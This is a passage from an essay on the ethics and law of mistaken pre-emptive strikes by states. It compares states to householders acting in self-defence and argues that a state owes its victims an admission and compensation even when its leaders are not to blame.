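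The best argument for giving states some latitude comes from cases in which they have as little time as the householder. If radar shows missiles on their way, a government may have minutes to decide, and a rule that permits a response only if the missiles are real doesn't help it decide. The legal journal JUSTICE quotes a standard meant for threats that are hard to pin down, under which a state may treat an attack as imminent if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for doing so. This is the reasonable-belief rule with an outside check on the state's reasons. It suits a sudden alarm much better than a danger that may arrive in five years, which leaves time to find out more.

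States also differ from householders because they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Hathaway and Khan complain that legal scholars treat each mistaken strike as an isolated event and pay little attention to patterns. If one strike in 50 hits the wrong people and a government orders 500, it should expect about ten such errors, even if its officers had good reasons every time. The government chose that risk for its own benefit, so there is a strong case for making it pay the victims without requiring them to prove carelessness.

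If a government bombs a missile site on good evidence that proves wrong, and its leaders had no time to check further, they may deserve little or no blame. They have still wronged the people they killed, and their state owes the survivors an admission and compensation. If they had a month to check and did not use it, they also deserve blame.
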